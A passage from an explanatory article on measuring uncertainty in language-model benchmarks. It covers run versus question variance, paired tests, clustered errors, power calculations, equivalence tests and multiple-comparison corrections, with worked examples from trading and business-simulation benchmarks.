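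Treating all 12 scores as independent gives 0.74, which is wrong for both purposes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this mistake on 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, with five runs of each. For a typical model, treating the 495 results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99.

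To compare the models, the evaluator applies the same steps to the differences in the last column. Their variance is $(1+4+1+0)/3=2$. The intra-query variance of a difference is the sum of the two models' intra-query variances, $1.5+1.5=3$, because A's runs are independent of B's. The inter-query variance is therefore $2-3/3=1$. The inter-query variance was by far the larger part for A alone, but for the difference it is only a third of the intra-query variance. Both models do better on the first two questions than on the last two, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the variation in difficulty, while the variances from run noise add.

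These estimates are very rough because there are so few questions. The estimate for paired differences can even be negative when the true value is small. A negative estimate means only that the true value is too small to measure with these data.

### Run noise after pairing

Wang found the same pattern in millions of scored answers from many real benchmarks. The paper's "all-pairs" method computes the score differences between every pair of models on a benchmark, question by question, and splits the variance of each pair's differences into run noise and question noise. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, since it is clear which of those models scores higher. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, which are common in practice, the run noise in a paired comparison was usually larger than the question noise.

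Suppose two language models have the same probability $u$ of solving any given question, and $u$ varies between questions according to a Beta$(p,1-p)$ distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are either easy or very hard for both models, and $p$ is their average score. Each model's total variance is then $p(1-p)$, half of it inter-query and half intra-query. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the inter-query half and doubles the intra-query half, so the difference has the same variance, $p(1-p)$, as one model's score.

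Real models don't have identical strengths, so some variance between questions remains after the subtraction. Wang nevertheless found that the total variance usually stayed close to $p(1-p)$, even where the split between runs and questions changed. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, the variance was mostly between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly between runs at 0.8, with a similar total at both.

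On HumanEval, pairing alone reduced the detectable gap from 11 points to 8, and averaging many runs of each problem reduces it further, to between 2 and 4 points depending on the models. Variance is proportional to the square of the detectable gap, so variation between questions must account for only a sixteenth to a quarter of the variance that remains after pairing. With those fractions, five runs per problem would bring the detectable gap down to 4 or 5 points.

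One exception is when models score near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the noise is closer to what independent guessing would produce. Another is that some Llama models varied less between runs than expected, and Wang says the cause is probably faulty settings. All the data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, whereas profits and Sharpe ratios can take any value and are sometimes extreme. A trading benchmark therefore has to measure how much of its own variation comes from runs and how much from questions.

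An evaluator who averages over runs also assumes that the better model is the one with higher expected accuracy on a single attempt. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and model B has 61%. With enough runs, an evaluator could be sure that B is better by this measure. But a user who asked either model each question many times and took the majority answer would get nearly every question right.

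### The spread of whole-benchmark scores

Evaluators often run a whole benchmark a few times and report how much the overall score varies. In the worked example, A's three overall scores are 4.75, 5.00 and 5.25, which have a variance of 0.0625. The question-by-question estimate of the same quantity is $W/Q=1.5/4=0.375$, six times as large, because A's good and bad luck on different questions happened to cancel within each run.

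Such accidents are common because three overall scores provide only two independent deviations from their mean, whereas the question-by-question method gets two from each question. Wang compared the methods in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on every question. Both were right on average, but the typical error was about 70% of the true value with overall scores and about 3% with the question-by-question method. The variance of the estimate was about 500 times larger with overall scores.

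The spread of overall scores also leaves out question noise, however many runs there are. Every run uses the same questions, so a set that happens to suit A raises all of A's overall scores together. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone. Such intervals describe how the score would vary on the same tasks, but readers will probably assume they also cover new tasks.

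Overall scores are still useful for checking the question-by-question method's assumption that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. Reusing one sampling seed for all the questions breaks this assumption, as Ali found, and so would a change at the provider that affected one whole run. If overall scores vary much more than $W/Q$ predicts over many runs, something is probably shifting whole runs at a time. In repeated tests of reasoning, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that such shifts accounted for only 0.6% of the variance in its comparison of models and 1.2% in its comparison of reasoning strategies.

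About a quarter of the variance in *ReasonBENCH* remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for the system, the question, the combination of the two and the repeat. Luck on individual questions would be included in that quarter, so the low percentages don't mean that run noise was negligible.

### More runs or more questions

Zhou and colleagues calculated the most that repeated runs could achieve. A single run of each question gives a variance proportional to $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}+\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}$, and infinitely many runs would leave only $\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}$. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most

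$$1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}$$

The test covered 16 models at a temperature of 0.3, with five runs per problem. Averaging over repeated runs would divide the variance of a typical model's score by 1.34, which would make its confidence interval 14% narrower. The largest reduction was a factor of 1.71, or a 23% narrower interval. There was little variation between runs to average out, because in about 80% of cases a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five.

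This differs from Wang's finding that averaging over runs helps greatly because the two papers measured different things. Zhou and colleagues' factor describes one model's score, where most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Wang's result describes the gap between two models' scores, where much of that variance cancels. On HumanEval, the fractions above imply that repeated runs can reduce the variance of the gap by a factor of 4 to 16. The low temperature in the LeetCode test probably also kept its run noise low.

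The table compares the two ways of doubling the number of answers, starting from five runs per question.

| What the evaluator estimates | Variance falls with ten runs per question by | Variance falls with twice the questions by |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score, typical LeetCode result | 3% | 50% |
| Gap between two models, HumanEval with more question noise | 19% | 50% |
| Gap between two models, HumanEval with less question noise | 38% | 50% |

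New questions are always the better use of a fixed number of answers, but someone has to write and check them. Let $c_p$ be the cost of a new question and $c_g$ the cost of one more run of it. With a fixed budget, the evaluator wants to minimise the product of the variance per question and the cost per question:

$$\left(\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}{R}\right)(c_p+Rc_g)$$

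Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives the best number of runs,

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{intra}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{inter}}}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If a new question costs as much as ten runs, the formula gives about two runs per question for the LeetCode figures and between five and twelve for the gap between two models on HumanEval. An evaluator who cares about the ranking should use the variances of the paired differences, ideally for models with similar scores, since those are the hardest to rank.

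The exact number of runs matters little because precision changes slowly near the optimum. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if an evaluator chooses five runs and problems turn out to cost ten times as much as assumed, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than the best possible one. They see measuring intra-query variance as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark, and found that a pilot with two or three runs was enough to measure it.

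### AlphaForgeBench's variance argument

A model's results on AlphaForgeBench vary about ten times less between runs of one question than between questions. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the benchmark's ranking reflects real differences in capability, but the ratio of the two spreads doesn't involve the gap between models. If all six models were copies of one model, the ratio would be the same, and sorting their averages would still produce a ranking.

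The ratio does show that more runs would add almost nothing to the precision of a model's average. The Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.26, mostly from differences between questions. The paper gives no exact figure for the spread between runs, but a tenth of 0.26 is 0.026. With 633 questions and five runs each, the variance of a model's average is

$$\frac{1}{633}\left(0.26^2+\frac{0.026^2}{5}\right)$$

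Run noise contributes about 0.2% of this total, so even infinitely many runs would leave the standard error at 0.010.

The data give better support than the researchers' own argument for the claim that the ranking would repeat. On the same questions and price histories, only run noise can change a model's average. This noise gives the gap between two models a standard error of $0.026\sqrt{2/(633\times5)}$, or about 0.0007. The smallest gap between neighbours in the table is 0.010, about 15 times larger. If a tenth is about right for every model, another five runs should give the same order.

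For annual return, Zhang and colleagues do compare the spread between runs, which they report as under 2 percentage points, with the 5.5-point gap between the first and last models. This is closer to the right comparison, but it exaggerates the importance of run noise by setting the spread of single results against a gap between averages. It also uses the widest gap in the table, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are only 0.3 points apart.

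An evaluator who wants to know whether the ranking would hold on new questions has to recompute the split on paired differences. The result depends on how strongly the models' expected scores correlate across questions, which the evaluator can't calculate from the published averages. The table shows several possible values, again with spreads of 0.26 and 0.026 for each model.

| Correlation between models | Spread of the difference between questions | Spread of the difference between runs | Run noise as a share of variance | Standard error of the gap |
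|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.2% | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.037 | 0.4% | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 2.0% | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 16.7% | 0.002 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the ten-to-one ratio has become one to one, yet the gap is estimated more precisely than in any other row. The ratio of run noise to question noise therefore doesn't indicate whether a ranking is trustworthy. That depends on the standard error of the gap, which ranges from more than the smallest gap in AlphaForgeBench to about a sixth of it.

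The correlation probably also differs between types of question. When a request states every rule and number, correct programs should make nearly the same trades. On the constructed questions of this type, all six models had Sharpe ratios within 0.03 of each other. When a request states only a goal, the models can differ much more. The calculation also treats the seven assets as fixed, so its result applies to new questions but not to new markets.

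### Trading Bitcoin directly

The same paper includes an experiment in which run noise was overwhelming. Zhang and colleagues had the six models trade Bitcoin directly throughout 2025. Each day, a model received recent prices and technical indicators and chose to buy, hold or sell. Buying put all its money into Bitcoin, and selling took it all out. Trades cost nothing. Each model repeated the full year five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7.

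At temperature zero, any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro chose the same action on only 36% to 48% of days. One run lost nearly half its money while others almost broke even, so an evaluator with a single run could have reported either result.

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 88% agreement, but it also held on more than 80% of days. Two unrelated traders who each held on 80% of days, and bought and sold on 10% each, would agree on 66% of days by chance. Similar actions also don't reliably produce similar results. DeepSeek V3.2's runs agreed on 84% of actions at temperature zero, yet their results ranged from a gain of about 10% to a loss of about 40%.

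The Sharpe ratios of Grok 4.1 Fast's five runs at temperature zero ranged from -2.11 to -0.70, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. As a rough comparison, this is more than 20 times the 0.026 assumed for the written strategies. Part of the difference arises because Sharpe ratios are noisier over one year of a single asset than over five years of seven assets.

The number of questions also matters. Luck in writing one strategy barely affects an average over 633 questions, but the Bitcoin experiment is effectively a single question, with only five runs to average out the noise. A direct-trading benchmark with hundreds of separate markets or periods could have much more stable averages, even if each run were just as erratic. A single price history also provides no way to estimate the variance between questions.

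### Business Arena and reliability coefficients

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also tests long sequences of decisions, but with more runs. It gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a simulated export shop for 30 days. The score is the shop's net worth at the end. Average scores over ten runs ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in the 150 scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2%.

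Pan and colleagues turn this split into a reliability coefficient, the intraclass correlation. For an average of $k$ runs it is

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the models' expected scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between runs of one model. The estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the models' ten-run averages minus a tenth of $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$, which is the same correction as before with models in place of questions. The coefficient was 0.626 for one run and 0.944 for an average of ten.

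Unlike AlphaForgeBench's ratio, this coefficient compares run noise with the differences between models. But $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ depends on which models are in the test. Adding a model increases it whenever that model's score is more than about one standard deviation above or below the average of the others. Meanwhile, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ stays about the same, so the coefficient rises even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the other models. Readers can recalculate the coefficient for different groups of models from the published averages and standard deviations.

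| Models in the test | Coefficient for one run | Coefficient for ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| All except MiniMax M2.5, the weakest | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| The six in places 4 to 9 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| The same six and MiniMax M2.5 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Removing the weakest model from the full field changes little, because several others also have low scores. But among the six in the middle, you can tell almost nothing from a single run about which is better. Adding MiniMax M2.5 to those six raises the coefficient from 0.07 to 0.47, even though their scores and the noise in them stay the same. The 0.94 for the full field is therefore no help in choosing between two of those six.

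A high coefficient can still leave the order of the top models uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average is $19,621 above GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the standard error of that gap is about $25,800, partly because Gemini's results varied unusually widely. When Pan and colleagues repeatedly split the ten runs in half, both halves had the same top three models, in any order, 98.7% of the time. The full rankings from the two halves had an average Spearman correlation of 0.898. The wide range of models also raises this figure, since a random half of the runs will rarely put a very weak model above a very strong one.

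A high coefficient can also be a reason not to repeat runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate it with questions in place of models. Their typical value of 0.744 means that runs of the same question mostly agree, so another run adds little information.

All 150 runs of *Business Arena* used the same simulated world, with one set of customers, competitors and market events. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient therefore applies only to that world. A model whose business style happened to suit that world would do well in all ten of its runs, and measuring this effect would require running every model in several worlds.

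## Testing whether the gap between two models exceeds the noise

To decide which of two models is better, an evaluator needs the gap between their scores and the standard error of that gap. A reliability coefficient isn't enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gave the basic formulas for language models. Later papers kept the approach but found that it fails on small benchmarks and on questions from only a few sources. They also added tests for purposes it doesn't cover.

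### From a gap to an interval

1. Before the test, write down the smallest gap that would matter, such as the improvement that would justify paying for a more expensive model.
2. Average each model's runs on each question and subtract one model's average from the other's. This gives one difference, $d_q$, for each of the $Q$ questions.
3. Average the differences to get the gap, $\bar d$, and compute its standard error with the formula below.
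4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval.
5. Report the gap with its interval and the number of questions, and compare the interval with the gap from step 1.

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar d)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{q}(d_q-\bar d)^2}$$

If an evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions and computed a 95% confidence interval for the gap each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. A gap is significant at the 5% level if its interval excludes zero, which is also when the p-value falls below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of measuring a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

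In the earlier example with 100 shared questions, A led B by 5 points with a standard error of 3.8, so the interval runs from -2.5 to 12.5 points. If the smallest gap that matters is 3 points, the test is inconclusive, because B could be slightly better or A much better.

Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how confidence intervals can change a conclusion based on counting wins. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on a set of math problems in several languages, while Galleon wins by 2.5 on a larger math benchmark. Only Galleon's lead is significant, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.8 points, because both of Dreadnought's intervals include zero.

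### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that each question is independent evidence. Ten questions about one passage of text are not, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the gap from every difference, adds up the results within each group (or cluster) $c$, and squares the totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{Q}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{q\in c}(d_q-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

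If the differences within a group are unrelated, they partly cancel in the inner sum, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as a single question.

The correction can be large even for one model's score. Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test.

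The formula needs many groups to work. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school math problem into a template with many variants. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the draw had ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

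A formula from survey research, the design effect, gives a rough idea of the loss. With $m$ questions per source and a correlation of $\rho$ between questions from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The correlation on GSM-Symbolic was about 0.74, so using ten variants per template multiplies the variance of the mean score by 7.7. The 100 problems therefore give about as much precision as 13 independent ones.

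An evaluator can also resample whole groups at random to see how much the score varies, but this doesn't solve the problem of having few groups. In Qiu's test, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. With 40 programming tasks from two code repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one repository, they never did, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

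Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot or the published results of earlier models, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. But when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%. To apply the method to the gap between two models, an evaluator should estimate the correlation from the differences between their scores, because these may be more or less alike within a source than the scores themselves.

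In the run plan with 120 requests and 50 market paths, every difference belongs to two groups, its request and its path. The evaluator can compute the clustered variance by request, add the clustered variance by path, and subtract the ordinary variance, which the first two both include. Suppose the gap varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.10 and between paths with one of 0.15, with a further 0.30 for each combination. Treating the 6,000 differences as independent gives a standard error of 0.0045. The correct value is

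$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{120}+\frac{0.15^2}{50}+\frac{0.30^2}{6000}}=0.023$$

This is five times as large. Most of it comes from the paths, so the evaluator should generate more paths before writing more requests.

### The paired bootstrap and the sign-flip test

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by simulation instead of with a formula. This is useful for metrics that aren't simple averages, which may have no convenient formula.

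1. Draw $Q$ questions at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both models' scores on this same set of questions, and subtract.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

The method is paired because it uses the same draw for both models. When questions are related, the evaluator draws them in whole groups. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) applies the method with 1,000 draws and averages each model's scores over several random seeds within each draw. Since it resamples the questions but not the seeds, its intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of seeds.

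Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions, where it gives nearly the same answer as the formula.

The sign-flip test assumes, as its null hypothesis, that two models are interchangeable, so a difference of +2 on a question would be as likely as one of -2.

1. Compute the gap from the real differences.
2. Give each difference a random sign and compute the gap again.
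3. Repeat this many times, or go through every combination of signs if there are few questions.
4. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

In the earlier worked example with four questions, the differences were 2, -1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. Six of the 16 possible sign combinations give a total of at least 4 or at most -4, so the p-value is 6/16, or 0.375. Even if A had won on all four questions, the p-value would have been 2/16, or 0.125. This test needs at least six questions to produce a significant result at the 0.05 level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program for comparing models, tries every combination for up to 12 questions and uses random signs for more.

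When answers are scored right or wrong, only the questions on which the models disagree affect the result. The test then becomes McNemar's test, which calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In the example with 100 questions, only A was right on 10 and only B on 5, so the probability for 15 tosses is 0.30. The interval method gives a p-value of 0.19. The two p-values differ because the models disagree on so few questions, and neither is close to significant.

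### The gaps in AlphaForgeBench

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps between models in AlphaForgeBench as "statistically reliable" because the variation between runs is small. The table below gives a rough test of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking by Sharpe ratio, calculated from the published averages and spreads. This test is not from the paper. It treats the 633 questions as independent, ignores the pairing and holds the seven assets fixed. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.262^2+0.268^2)/633}=0.015$.

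| Pair | Gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval | Correlation at which pairing would make the gap significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.061 | 4.1 | 0.032 to 0.090 | Already significant |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.7 | -0.020 to 0.040 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.012 | 0.8 | -0.018 to 0.042 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 | 0.024 | 1.5 | -0.007 to 0.055 | 0.38 |
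| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.013 | 0.8 | -0.017 to 0.043 | 0.82 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro's lead clearly exceeds the noise. The other four gaps are small enough that they could easily reverse on a new set of 633 questions, though the ranking would probably repeat on the same questions, as found earlier.

Pairing the scores by question could make the gaps significant if the two models' scores are correlated strongly enough. The last column gives the correlation at which each gap would reach 1.96 standard errors. A correlation of 0.5 would be enough for the gap between Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 but not for the other three. At 0.9, all four would be significant. However, many of the requests may be variations on a few well-known trading rules, and such clustering could increase the standard errors.

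### Overlapping error bars

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap is a common but poor way to compare them, because the bars show the uncertainty of each score and not of the gap. Suppose two scores have the same standard error, $s$, and come from separate sets of questions. Their 95% bars just touch when the gap is $3.92s$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so this gap is 2.8 standard errors and has a p-value of about 0.006. Two models can therefore differ significantly even if their bars overlap slightly, and the overlap can be even larger when both models answer the same questions.

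It is also easy to mistake noise for a real gap. Arawjo (2026) reports in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies that publish error bars usually draw them one standard error long in each direction. When two such bars just touch, the gap between the models is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which gives a p-value of 0.16. Many charts don't label which kind of error bar they use.

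The shaded bands in AlphaForgeBench's charts of cumulative returns are also too narrow to serve as error bars. Zhang and colleagues compare the best and worst models' curves using bands that cover only the middle half of five runs. The bands therefore leave out the outer half of the run noise and all of the question noise.

### How many questions a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a real gap of a given size. If the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall below the significance threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. Power reaches 80% when the true gap is 2.8 standard errors. On HumanEval, with a correlation of 0.5, a measured gap of 7.7 points is significant, but the true gap has to be about 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

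Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap that matters, $\omega^2$ the variance between questions of the difference in expected scores, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the two models' intra-query variances. With $R$ runs per question,

$$Q=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2+\dfrac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{R}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9, there is no run noise and the gap is 3 points. The formula gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The table gives the numbers for right-or-wrong questions when both models solve about half of them and answer each question once.

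| True gap | No pairing | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 | 11,800 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 780 | 470 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 | 120 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. To detect a true Sharpe gap of 0.010 between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, AlphaForgeBench would need about 11,300 questions without pairing, or about 1,100 with pairing if the models' scores had a correlation of 0.9.

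For a benchmark of 198 questions with plausible variances, Miller calculates that going from one run to ten reduces the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for extra runs. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run. This removes the noise between runs but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra runs can't reduce that variance.

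When a test has low power, the significant gaps are also larger on average than the true ones, because only an unusually large measured gap can pass the threshold.

### Small benchmarks

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. This approximation can be poor when a benchmark has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that expert-written benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

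Simulations with known true accuracies measured how often each method's interval contained the true value on tests of between 3 and 100 questions. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The formula fails most obviously when a model answers every question correctly. The scores then have no variance, so 20 correct answers out of 20 give an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap has the same flaw, since every draw from 20 correct answers is also perfect. The standard paired interval and clustered standard errors were also too narrow.

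For one model's score on right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing the results, then updates on them. After $S$ correct answers out of $N$, the accuracy follows a Beta$(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of 84%.

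To compare two models, an evaluator can draw thousands of accuracies from each model's distribution, subtract the second model's from the first's, and take the middle 95% of the differences. The share of positive differences is the probability that the first model is better. If the first model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the second answers 55, that probability is about 76%. This method ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A paired version simulates many combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by how well it fits the observed answers, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences.

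Bowyer and colleagues anticipate the objection that the standard formulas work well enough when their assumptions hold. They reply that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. Arawjo (2026) has since cast doubt on the last claim, finding in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the paired Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. A likely cause is that the method draws its 10,000 combinations at random before using the data, and fewer of them fit the answers as the number of questions grows. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the bootstrap and advises against it below 100 questions.

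The choice of starting assumption, or prior, is another point of dispute. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that Bayesian intervals perform well when the evaluator can specify a suitable prior. In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their method assumes, which favours the method. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones.

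This work is less useful for trading benchmarks because the Wilson and Beta formulas apply to right-or-wrong scores, not to profits or Sharpe ratios. The sign-flip test does apply if the hypothesis of interest is that the models are interchangeable. With only a few dozen requests or market paths, collecting more data is safer than trusting any interval.

### An insignificant gap is not a tie

A test can fail to find a difference because the models are equal or because it has too few questions. To show that two models are nearly equal, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The usual one consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that A is better by more than a margin $m$ and the other to reject the possibility that B is. Both succeed when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. (It is a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% chance of error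 on one side.)

For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unpaired 90% interval for the gap in Sharpe ratio runs from about -0.015 to 0.035. An evaluator with a margin of 0.05 could call the two models equivalent. With a margin of 0.03, the evaluator could conclude neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two models are equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

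A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but calls these differences "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The largest was 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin that the benchmark also uses for its difficulty levels.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, none of which stated a margin in advance. Singh also compressed one model with two methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 math problems. The versions disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, but the disagreements nearly cancelled, so their scores differed by only 0.58 points. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different random sample of text for the compression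 reversed the order of the two methods.

The number of questions an equivalence test needs depends on how often the models disagree. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which only one of them is right, and the true gap is zero, Singh's formula is

$$Q=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of questions. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,164 questions, compared with 7,727 without pairing. Singh intends this to give 80% power, but both one-sided tests have to succeed, and the chance of that is only about 60%. To reach 80% power, the second number in the brackets should be 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions.

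### Fifteen pairs at once

Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real would be about 37%. This is lower than the 54% for 15 independent tests because the pairs share models. Holm's correction keeps the chance at or below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by 15, the second by 14 and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The gap for that pair and the gaps for all later pairs count as not significant.

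The next table applies the correction to the rough unpaired calculation for AlphaForgeBench. It starts with the fifth-smallest p-value because the four smallest, which are for Gemini 3 Pro's leads over the four lowest-ranked models, pass easily.

| Order | Pair | p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00004 | 11 | 0.0005 | Yes |
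| 6 | Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0012 | 9 | 0.011 | Yes |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 | 0.0028 | 8 | 0.022 | Yes |
| 9 | Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.016 | 7 | 0.11 | No |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 0.019 | 6 | 0.12 | No |

Of the 15 pairs, ten have a significant gap before the correction and eight after it. The other five have uncorrected p-values above 0.12.

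An evaluator who planned to test only one pair doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but picking the most interesting pair after seeing the scores is in effect testing all of them. Chandrahas therefore corrected for all 36 pairs when testing the eight gaps between neighbours in a published MMLU ranking of nine models. Three of the eight gaps were not significant even with 14,042 questions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. The tests were unpaired because only the overall accuracies were public. Paired tests would probably have found more significant differences.

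### A replay of real trading decisions

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* to compare three models as traders. They gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models the same 416 situations, which trading agents had faced on a live platform over seven days in June 2026. They scored each decision by regret, which is how far its result fell short of the best achievable result, and capped extreme values.

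Average regret ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). All the intervals overlapped, which proves little by itself, but no other model differed significantly from the leading model when tested against it either. The smallest p-value after Holm's correction was 0.46.

The intervals came from a bootstrap that resampled whole days and then eight-hour blocks within them, because decisions made on the same day depend on the same market movements. Barton and colleagues found in their other data that treating each trade as independent made intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. With only seven days to resample, even these intervals may be too narrow. Wider intervals would leave the differences insignificant but make it harder to show that the models are equal. The researchers also set no margin for an equivalence test.

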